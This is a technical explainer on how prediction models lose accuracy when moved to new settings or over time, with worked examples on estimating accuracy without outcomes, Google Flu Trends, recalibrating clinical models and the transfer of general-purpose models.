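TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Its items include describing how the development and test data differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome, and justifying the sample size. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study with a poorly designed test can still satisfy every item.

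PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased and whether they apply to the reader's setting. A review that used it, *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, reports that it has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover whether the data are representative, whether predictors would be available at the time of use, and whether there is a risk of leakage, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*.

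Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring and many medical devices. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as that purpose requires. Article 10 doesn't require external validation or set a sample size or minimum accuracy. A developer could therefore comply by using a random split of representative data, without measuring the variation between sites.

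As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already needed outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Developers can find the date that applies to them in the consolidated law.

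## Can accuracy in a new place be estimated before outcomes are known there?

A hospital considering an outside model that predicts whether cancer will recur within five years can run it on its own patients today, but it won't know for five years which predictions were right. Several methods try to estimate the model's accuracy in the meantime, using cases with known outcomes from the original setting and cases from the new setting whose outcomes aren't yet known. Each estimate relies on an assumption about how inputs and outcomes are related in the new setting, and the hospital can't check that assumption from the new inputs alone.

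### Why inputs aren't enough

The earlier test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of patients and gives a wrong answer for 11%. At a second clinic, it flags 31% of patients. The increase could come from a prevalence shift, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, or from a covariate shift, with the PPV unchanged.

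| | First clinic | Second clinic, prevalence shift | Second clinic, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| PPV | 47% | 77% | 47% |
| Wrong answers | 11% | 13% | 18% |

The second clinic sees the same 31% in both cases, so it can't tell whether to expect 13% or 18% of answers to be wrong. Other explanations would imply different error rates.

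Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Without restrictions on the model, one can work out its accuracy in the new setting only if one's assumptions, together with the original data and the new inputs, determine the probability of each outcome given the inputs. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible predictor for the new setting, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift.

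### Reweighting the original cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, importance weighting gives the right answer on average. It multiplies each original case's loss by how much more common that kind of case is in the new setting. With $p$ and $q$ for the densities of inputs in the two settings,

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

In the earlier two-group example, group A made up 80% of the source and 30% of the target, and the system's source loss was 0.1 on group A and 0.3 on group B. Importance weighting gives each group A case a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each group B case a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The predicted target loss is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.24, up from 0.14 in the source. The true target loss is 0.31, because the loss on group B rises to 0.4 there. Importance weighting therefore predicts 0.10 of the 0.17 increase and misses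 the 0.07 caused by a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

If only prevalence changes, the weights depend on the outcome instead, and the clinic can calculate them from the share of patients flagged. If $\pi$ is the unknown prevalence at the second clinic, then $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.31$, so $\pi$ is 30%. The clinic still has to decide which kind of shift to assume.

The ratio $q(X)/p(X)$ is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. A common approach is to train a second model to tell the two settings apart, as Cai and colleagues did. If this model gives a case a probability $s$ of coming from the new setting, the case's weight is proportional to $s/(1-s)$. A few very large weights can make the forecast unstable, as with recommender logs. If earlier decisions also determined which outcomes the original hospital recorded, each case needs a second weight, as in Ulichney and Coston's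 formula.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the full ratio. It sorts each input, and the model's predictions, into ten bins, then weights the original cases so that they fill the bins in the same proportions as the new cases. Of the sets of weights that do this, it picks the one closest to equal, which limits the instability.

They compared this with other ways of calculating weights on 292 shifts, made by splitting three datasets on one input at a time. Their method detected 76.5% of the shifts that raised the model's error and gave a false alarm for 5.6% of the others. Weights from a second model detected about as many (75.7%) but gave false alarms for 17.1%. On American census data from different states and years, the method detected 97.8% of harmful shifts, compared with 83.5% for the second model's weights. False alarms were impossible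 in that test because every shift was harmful. When the model's average error had risen by between 0.24 and 0.34, the method's forecasts were off by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.167 for the second model's weights.

This result is surprisingly good for census data, where Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift usually dominates. The two studies used different pairs of places and years, which may explain the difference. The method's guarantee requires that a single model could do well in both settings. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise no kind of reweighting can be expected to work. In the two-group example, their method would also forecast 0.24, because its weights come only from the inputs.

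### The model's own confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and the average of these probabilities is a simple forecast of accuracy. It is usually too optimistic, since a model can be badly calibrated in a setting it wasn't trained for. Garg and colleagues instead choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it in the original setting equals the error rate there. If a model is 90% accurate in the original setting and 10% of its answers there have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of its answers in the new setting fall below 0.7, the forecast is 75% accuracy.

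The method assumes that the share of answers below the threshold continues to match the share of wrong answers. The best version's forecasts were off by less than 5 percentage points on average for corrupted photographs, new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, and satellite images. The method worked much less well when the categories were the same but contained new kinds of things, such as a dog category with breeds absent from the training data. In four such tests, the average error was between 7 and 18 points.

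Garg and colleagues also prove that the method correctly forecasts accuracy in a simple model where a shortcut becomes less reliable. In that model, errors and low-confidence answers both come from cases where the shortcut suggests the wrong answer, so both grow in proportion as such cases become more common. The proof requires the genuine signal to stay as strong as before. If that signal weakens, the method can overestimate accuracy.

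### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to look at many models at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each one's accuracy in its original setting against its accuracy in a new one. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line after a rescaling that stretches out values near 0% and 100%:

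$$\Phi^{-1}(A_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_P) + b$$

Here $A_P$ and $A_Q$ are a model's accuracies in the two settings, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The line explained 98% of the variation for satellite images from later years. Logistic regressions and large neural networks often fell on the same line.

When such a line exists, the model that does best in the original setting is probably the best choice for the new one too. But $a$ and $b$ come from models whose accuracy in the new setting is already known, so the line alone can't predict accuracy in a place where outcomes aren't yet known. Such a line also doesn't always exist. When Miller and colleagues tested models on the tumour images from WILDS, those with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital.

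Gardner and colleagues found a similar relationship in TableShift, their collection of 15 prediction tasks using tabular data (rows of recorded facts such as age and income). Across all the tasks and 19 types of model, the correlation between accuracy in the original and new settings was 0.81. On eleven tasks, a well-tuned standard model lost between 1 and 6 percentage points. The exceptions to the trend came from the other four, where the outcome rate had changed most:

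| What the model predicted | What differed in the new setting | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil answers the next question correctly | School | 34 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 23 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14 |
| Low rate of degree completion | Type of college | 11 |

Accuracy in the original setting and the change in the outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new setting. But the new outcome rate is usually unknown until outcomes are known, so this relationship usually can't be used to predict accuracy in advance.

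The 0.81 also combines different tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in every setting. This makes it weaker evidence for choosing among models for one task. Liu and colleagues often found a much weaker relationship within single pairs of places or periods. A small loss of accuracy can also mean that a model was less accurate to begin with. In TableShift, methods designed to withstand shifts narrowed the gap by doing worse in the original setting, without doing better in the new one.

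Sometimes models that are more accurate in the original setting are less accurate in the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, where the colour usually matched the label in the training data but was a weaker clue in the new setting. Models that did better in the original setting also did better in the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse there when many were wrong. A likely reason is that wrong labels make a digit's shape less useful for predicting its label, so models can score higher in the original setting by relying on colour.

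A line can also appear because many models give everyone the same answer. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) predicted income from census records that a language model had converted into lists of numbers, and many of the resulting models did this. The accuracy of such models in a given place is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so they all fall at the same point on the graph. This can make the fit look strong even if the other models don't follow a line.

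### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated the line relating accuracy in the original and new settings without using outcomes from the new one. They measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires only inputs. When the networks' accuracies in the two settings lay on a line, so did their rates of agreement, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to forecast accuracy in the new setting.

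For satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. For a network with 60% accuracy in the original setting, this line gives a forecast of about 55% in the new one, while the true accuracy line gives 53%. Across the datasets where the pattern held, the average forecast error was 2 percentage points or less.

A developer can check whether the agreement rates lie on a line before trusting the forecast. For the tumour images, they didn't (the line explained only 23% of the variation). Baek and colleagues also found that the slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks, not for logistic regressions, random forests or the other models they tried, which rules out many of the clinical models and risk scores in use. No established theory explains why the lines match, so it is hard to say in advance when they will.

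### How the methods compare

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten forecasting methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by forecast accuracy and by true accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

| New setting | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
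|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Familiar objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| New camera-trap locations (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Photographs of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

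The last two rows come from tests on a subgroup where a shortcut fails. In the training photographs, most blond people are women. Models learn that connection and tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then counts these errors as correct. On the chest X-rays, six of the ten methods had negative correlations, so they tended to rank the worse models higher.

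To check the explanation, Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on subgroups without a strong shortcut, using one category of picture at a time from another dataset. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so small subgroups alone don't make the methods fail. Garg and colleagues' method did poorly on all three of the benchmark's shortcut datasets, which shows how much their proof depends on its simple model. The benchmark measures only whether a method ranks models correctly, so a method could do well on it and still forecast 90% accuracy for a model that achieves 70%.

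Comparing a model's answers with those of an unrelated model might expose errors it makes confidently, but so far this has improved accuracy estimates only slightly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, blend the tested model's answers with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text from the web. They then estimate the tested model's accuracy from how closely it agrees with the blend. Their estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. When they used SigLIP, another general-purpose model, the average error was 7.32 points.

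### When the records are wrong

Reweighting treats a change in the inputs as a change in the people, but the change may come from a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the service failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and entered zeros, in which case their chance of leaving hasn't changed.

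They simulated both situations, and a mixture of the two, to measure how far forecasts were from the model's true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity and PPV. Optimal transport, in the last column, pairs each new record with an old one and assumes that the outcome stayed the same.

| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
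| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost perfect when people's listening behaviour had changed, but it did worse than assuming no change when the service had lost records of their listening. In that case, the method gave extra weight to people who really had stopped listening, and they were more likely to leave than the people whose records were lost.

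Leest and colleagues propose an alternative that first recreates the fault in old records with known outcomes. For example, if a fault has erased the ages of 60% of new subscribers, the method erases the ages of 60% of old subscribers. It then reweights the old records using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, and measures the model's accuracy on the reweighted records. When data were missing in the subscription example, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 with no adjustment. It was the most accurate method in most of the tests.

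The datasets were real but the faults were simulated, and the researchers specified which faults the method should recreate. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the forecasts got worse with each fault they left out. The method could help a company with good records of its own data processing, but a hospital that doesn't know how another system codes its blood tests can't recreate the difference.

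### When a change in inputs is a useful alarm

Many organisations set up an alert for changes in the inputs instead of forecasting accuracy. The two-group example shows when such an alert is informative.

| What changes | Average loss | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Group A falls from 80% to 30% of people; the losses stay at 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.24 | Correct |
| The same change in mix, but the loss is 0.2 in both groups | 0.20 to 0.20 | False |
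| The mix stays the same, but the loss on group A rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 | Silent |

An alarm that detects changes in the inputs is most useful when the model relies on the input that changed, or when it handles the new kind of case badly. The alarm also helps find data faults, because a sudden rise in missing values needs investigating whether or not it affects accuracy. It tends to give false warnings when the changed input hardly affects the predictions, and it tends to miss the problem when the same inputs become associated with different outcomes.

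Leest and colleagues followed a simulated version of the subscription service for twelve weeks, with outcomes known only after 37 days. In week 6, the service failed to match a large share of subscribers to their profiles, but fixing this would hardly have improved the model. An error in how the service recorded payment types mattered more. In week 8, the model's accuracy dropped sharply as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers' forecast of accuracy missed this drop, although it accounted for both the changes in the subscribers and the known faults.

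Even a few outcomes can show which kind of shift has occurred when the inputs alone can't. The second clinic in the diagnostic example could check whether 50 flagged patients have the disease. About 39 of them would have it under a prevalence shift and about 24 under a covariate shift, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. The hospital with the five-year cancer model can't get outcomes for new patients as quickly, but it could run the model on patients it treated six years ago, if their records contain the same inputs and treatment hasn't changed much since.

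## How does accuracy change over time, and what restores it?

A model can lose accuracy even if it stays in the same hospital, because the hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The overall level of the predicted risks usually becomes inaccurate first, and it is also the easiest thing to correct.

### What a weekly plot can show

Suppose a hospital plots the observed-to-expected ratio for deaths every week. Changes over time can take three forms.

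| Pattern | What the plot looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | A slow slope over months or years | Surgery gets safer, so fewer patients die than an old model predicts |
| Sudden break | A step from one week to the next | A laboratory starts reporting in different units |
| Seasonal change | A wave that repeats every year | A model predicts too few pneumonia deaths each winter |

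Gradual drift requires regular updates to the model. After a sudden change in accuracy, staff should look for the cause before they change the model, because retraining it on faulty records would make it reproduce their errors. If accuracy rises and falls with the seasons, the model may need the time of year as an input.

Weekly figures are noisy, though. If the model expects 20 deaths a week, chance alone will put the ratio of observed to expected deaths between about 0.56 and 1.44 in most weeks. A sudden doubling of the ratio would show up almost at once, but a 10% decline over a year would not. Quarterly totals, with 260 expected deaths, narrow the range to roughly 0.88 to 1.12. With less than a year of data, a hospital also can't tell gradual drift from the start of a seasonal wave.

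### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current flu levels one to two weeks ahead of official figures. The official U.S. figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. The model's only input was the share of a region's searches that used those terms.

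On 42 weeks of held-out data, Google Flu Trends' estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions. But the engineers had picked 45 search terms out of 50 million using only 1,152 data points, so some could have matched by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball were nearly selected because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season. The held-out weeks covered one more ordinary winter, so they were a poor test of whether the terms tracked flu or only the time of year.

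Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak that arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the system's estimates with CDC data.

| Epidemic in the United States | Model | $R^2$ with CDC figures | Estimated excess illness ÷ CDC's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
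| Spring 2009 | Original | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 0.98 (whole season) | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 0.90 | 2.68 |

$R^2$ stayed high because the estimates rose and fell with the CDC's figures. Like AUROC, it can be high even when the estimates are far too high or too low overall.

Google rebuilt Flu Trends in September 2009 with data from the start of that year's flu pandemic, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. The updated model's worst failure came in the week of 13 January 2013, when it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%.

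Google's own explanation, given by Copeland, Romano and colleagues in *Google Disease Trends*, was that news reports about flu led worried but healthy people to search for it. The system already filtered out sudden spikes in searches, but its engineers had designed the filter for spikes of three to seven days, and the 2012–13 surge lasted all season. Retraining the same model on data up to 2012 would have lowered the January estimate only to 8.21%.

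Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that the news was the main cause. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had also caused media panics, without errors of this kind. The estimates were also about 65% too high a year earlier, at the start of 2012, but this attracted little attention because flu was mild and the gap was only about one percentage point. Between August 2011 and September 2013, Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Lazer and colleagues attribute at least part of the error to changes in Google's search engine. In 2011 and 2012, Google began suggesting further searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could have caused a measurement shift by increasing flu searches without any increase in flu.

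Olson and colleagues suggest a third explanation, that the later epidemics differed from the earlier ones in timing, geography and the ages of the people who fell ill. The failed retraining doesn't show which explanation is right. Even if changes to the search engine caused the errors, retraining could have failed because most of the training data came from years before those changes. Outsiders couldn't investigate much further because Google kept the search terms secret. Google had a reason to do so, because publicity could distort the data, as when searches for one term jumped after the *New York Times* printed it.

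I find the search-engine explanation better supported than the news one, but the evidence is circumstantial.

 

Google changed the model again in 2013, reducing the effect of news coverage and switching to the elastic net. Lazer and colleagues found that the new model's estimate for the next season's peak was still about 30% too high. Over 30 weeks, its average error was 0.21 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.23 from a simple forecast based on earlier CDC reports and the time of year. Combining Flu Trends with the CDC reports and correcting for its recent errors reduced the average error to 0.09 percentage points.

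Google ended Flu Trends in 2015 without giving a reason. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) retrospectively corrected each weekly estimate using the previous three weeks of estimates and CDC reports. This cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, the service's worst season. The searches did contain useful information about flu, and routine correction could have prevented that season's failure.

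### Clinical models that drifted, and some that didn't

EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths after heart surgery, although its AUROC stayed fairly steady. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) therefore concluded in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* that it no longer suited contemporary surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe the same pattern in models of kidney injury built on 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models overestimated risk more and more as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. This happened with regression, random forests and neural networks.

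*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* reports a more recent case, a model of severe tooth loss based on a 2016 American health survey. By 2024, its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its observed-to-expected ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so it predicted about 27% more cases than there were. The data come from surveys rather than from a clinic using the model, so the predictions are unlikely to have changed the outcomes. On a different national survey, the ratio was 1.35, so the model predicted too few cases, and the error was larger than the one caused by eight years of drift.

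Some models lose little accuracy over time. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the models, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, and net benefit did not change significantly at the thresholds of interest.

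Most of the researchers worked for a software vendor, and the test covered only three or four years, compared with nine for the veterans' models. Still, the result shows that a pandemic doesn't always ruin a model's accuracy. But one hospital shut down a sepsis model during the pandemic after its alert rate more than doubled. A model can even fit better over time. *External validation of the improving partial risk adjustment in surgery (PRAIS-2) model* found that a model that predicts deaths after children's heart surgery was best calibrated in the most recent group of patients.

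### Repairs, from least to most local data

The two cheapest repairs adjust a model's predictions without changing how it combines its inputs. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is the original risk, the recalibrated risk $p_{\text{new}}$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

Shifting the intercept means fixing $b$ at 1 and estimating only $a$ from local outcomes. This multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same number, as the earlier correction for prevalence did. Rescaling the slope means estimating $b$ as well, which moderates predictions that are too extreme or spreads out predictions that are too close together.

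Take three equally large groups of patients in an invented hospital.

| Original prediction | Observed outcomes | After shifting the intercept ($a=-0.49$) | After rescaling too ($a=-0.61$, $b=0.72$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| 60% | 42% | 48% | 42% |

For the last group, the original odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and their logarithm is 0.405. Applying the correction gives 0.72 × 0.405 − 0.61 = −0.318, which converts to a risk of 42%.

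Shifting the intercept lowers the average predicted risk from 33% to the correct 25%, but it makes the predictions for the low-risk group, which were already accurate, too low. Rescaling corrects the predictions for all three groups but requires more data. With 100 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the intercept shift would be about −0.77 to −0.21, so the hospital could be confident that the predicted risks were too high overall. The interval for the slope would be about 0.44 to 1.00, so the hospital could not be sure that the slope needed changing.

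Neither repair can improve ranking. As long as $b$ is positive, the formula preserves the order of the risks, so AUROC stays the same.

To change how a model ranks cases, developers have to re-estimate its coefficients, the weights on the individual inputs. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tested re-estimation and two forms of recalibration on a model of complications after lung surgery, using Chinese patients. AUROC was 0.694 originally, 0.695 after either form of recalibration (presumably a rounding difference) and 0.703 after re-estimation, a small gain that could easily be chance. Re-estimation also made the weight for chronic kidney disease ten times larger and reversed the weight for open-chest surgery, so that it lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. Changes this drastic can be a sign of too little data.

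Full local retraining also lets developers choose new inputs. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (De Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial model from Amsterdam on intensive care patients in Leiden. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam and 0.72 in Leiden. Retraining on Leiden's patients from 2011 to 2015 raised it to 0.79 on patients from 2018 and 2019, and adding two more years of training data made no further difference. The Leiden version also had extra inputs, such as the patient's medical specialty, so local weights may not explain the whole gain. The locally trained sepsis model has the same problem because it also changed in several ways at once.

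*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that re-estimating a model's coefficients never did better than recalibration and often needed far more data to do as well. Recalibration worked best when updates were frequent and used only the latest data. It may be enough even when individual risk factors change in importance. In a Polish intensive care registry covering 2010 to 2020, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the model's ranking and calibration slope held up in later patients, and the main change was in the intercept.

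### Does training for robustness remove the need?

Domain generalisation aims to train a model on several settings so that it works in a new one without any local data. Some methods penalise a model for relying on signals whose link to the outcome varies between the training settings, such as hospitals. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) re-examined specialised methods for which earlier papers had reported clear gains. It compared them with ordinary training on seven image collections, using the same kind of network and the same tuning effort for every method. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of the specialised methods.

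The later comparisons on tabular data, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* and TableShift, report similar results. Specialised training can help when developers know which shortcut to remove, as with the pneumonia model trained to ignore the direction of the X-ray.

Even a much better method would not eliminate all drift, because some changes cannot be predicted from past data. Searches made before 2008 could not have been used to predict how Google would redesign its search page in 2011, and old records cannot be used to predict how much safer heart surgery will be in ten years.

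### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A hospital can check some things on the day they happen, such as the share of missing values and the number of patients flagged. To measure accuracy, it has to wait for outcomes, and recent outcomes are incomplete. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths within 30 days among a group of patients, and 40% of such deaths normally occur in the first seven days. After seven days, the hospital should compare the deaths so far with 40. If it compares them with 100, the model will appear to overestimate risk at the newest points on the hospital's plot, even when its predictions are accurate.

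Checking early outcomes gives a quicker warning than waiting the full 30 days, but it can mislead if a new treatment delays deaths without preventing them. Official records can also be provisional, such as the CDC's flu figures, which it revises for weeks as late reports come in. Kandula and Shaman found that in one of ten regions, the CDC's first figures were about as far from the final ones as Flu Trends' estimates were. Where staff act on a model's predictions, a low observed-to-expected ratio may also mean that treatment worked, in which case recalibrating would be a mistake.

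### Why every update needs a new test

Updating a good model can make it worse. In simulations where the event rate stayed constant, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was not updated. There was no drift to correct, so the updates could only fit chance variation.

Developers should compare the old and updated versions of a model on later patients, as de Hond and colleagues did with their first two rounds of retraining, because a recalibrated model will look well calibrated on the patients used to recalibrate it. They should also keep the old version in case the new one does worse.

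The test should also cover the alerts that staff will receive. In the three-group example, a hospital that flags anyone with a predicted risk of 25% or more would flag the middle and high groups before recalibration. Recalibration lowers the middle group's predicted risk to 23%, which halves the number of alerts even though the ranking of patients hasn't changed.

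## Do general-purpose AI models transfer better?

Recalibrating or retraining a model requires outcome data from local patients, and a small clinic may have little of it. A general-purpose model might need less. Developers train such a model on data from a wide range of sources without specifying its exact task, so the same model can answer medical questions, write code or rank products. These models can work in settings where some specialised models can't run at all. But they have not always been more accurate in direct comparisons, and their test scores have been a poor guide to how much they help real users.

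General-purpose models might transfer better for two reasons. First, if their training data come from thousands of places, a new place is more likely to resemble one of them, and a shortcut that works at only one hospital does little to lower the training loss. Second, people can describe the local setting to the model. A risk formula built in Boston has no input for "this clinic is in a village and has no scanner", but a language model accepts that sentence along with the patient's symptoms.

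Coverage alone can't correct for conditional shift. Suppose patients with identical records have a 10% risk at hospital A and a 30% risk at hospital B. A model trained on equal numbers from both, without knowing who came from where, will predict 20% for all of them, which is wrong at both hospitals. Adding more patients from A and B won't change that. Including the hospital's name as an input fixes the predictions for A and B, but not for a new hospital C. Staff there would have to supply either information that explains the difference, such as the local treatment policy, or outcomes for some of their own patients. Broad training doesn't eliminate shortcuts either. For example, vision-language models have inferred rain from umbrellas.

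### Models for tables

A tabular foundation model is a general-purpose model for rows of recorded facts. The developers of TabPFN v2, a well-known example, trained it on a huge number of synthetic datasets. A hospital that uses it supplies a table $S$ of past patients with known outcomes, together with the inputs $x$ of a new patient, and the model returns a prediction

$$\hat{y} = f_\theta(x; S)$$

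without any change to its parameters $\theta$. If $S$ holds local patients, this is a quick form of local training. If $S$ comes from another hospital, the model faces the same problem of transfer as any other.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the harder case on nine datasets from TableShift and from Liu and colleagues' collection. It ranked seven models on four measures, including accuracy and AUROC. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

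| Model | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| ModernNCA (neural network) | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| Basic neural network | 6.75 | 6.00 |

TabPFN v2 was well behind the boosted trees in the new settings, but almost as far behind in the original ones, so its general training seems to have neither helped nor hurt its ability to transfer. XGBoost's lead over it was larger under conditional shift than under covariate shift, as expected, because a table of old cases contains no sign that outcomes have changed. TabPFN v2 is meant for small datasets, and these had up to 50,000 rows.

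Cheng and colleagues also describe TabPFN v2 as especially vulnerable to missing inputs, but their figures only partly support this. With a fifth of the inputs removed, its accuracy on yes-or-no predictions fell from 85.2% to 80.9%, while XGBoost's fell from 84.2% to 76.6%. On numerical predictions, TabPFN v2's typical error rose by 5%, compared with 28% for CatBoost.

*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model trained partly on synthetic data that mixes environments. Half of the training tasks each came from a single environment. The rest could mix up to four related environments, which differed in the mix of inputs, the prevalence of the outcome, what cases with each outcome looked like, or the causal process behind some inputs. The training data did not include labels showing which environment each case came from. TAFFY had the best average rank on all eleven benchmark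 collections in the study. These are ordinary benchmarks, so the result shows that varied training produced a good predictor, but not whether TAFFY loses less accuracy in a new setting.

### Recommenders on an unseen catalogue

Many recommenders learn a separate list of numbers for each product from past clicks. They can't rank a product nobody has clicked on, so they can't move to a new catalogue without retraining. A content-based recommender uses titles and descriptions instead, so it can score any product that has them.

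*ORBIT* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two content-based recommenders, both trained on Amazon book reviews, on web browsing. One of them, HLLM, is built on a large language model. The test used 1,024 browsing sessions from American volunteers, and the recommender had to find the next page among 87 million. *ORBIT* also tested nine general language models that had not been trained as recommenders. The researchers gave each model the titles of the pages in a session, asked it to write a search query and retrieved the closest pages.

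| System | Recall@10 on Amazon books | Sessions with the next page in the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE (trained on books) | 0.076 | 2 of 1,024 | 4 |
| HLLM (trained on books) | 0.111 | 9 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not tested | 13 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 11 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | 3 | 21 |

HLLM's recall fell from 11% on books to 0.9% on web pages, but the web-page catalogue is 176 times larger. Its recall was about 5,500 times what picking ten items at random would achieve on books, and about 77,000 times on web pages. The fall in recall is therefore weak evidence of how well HLLM transferred.

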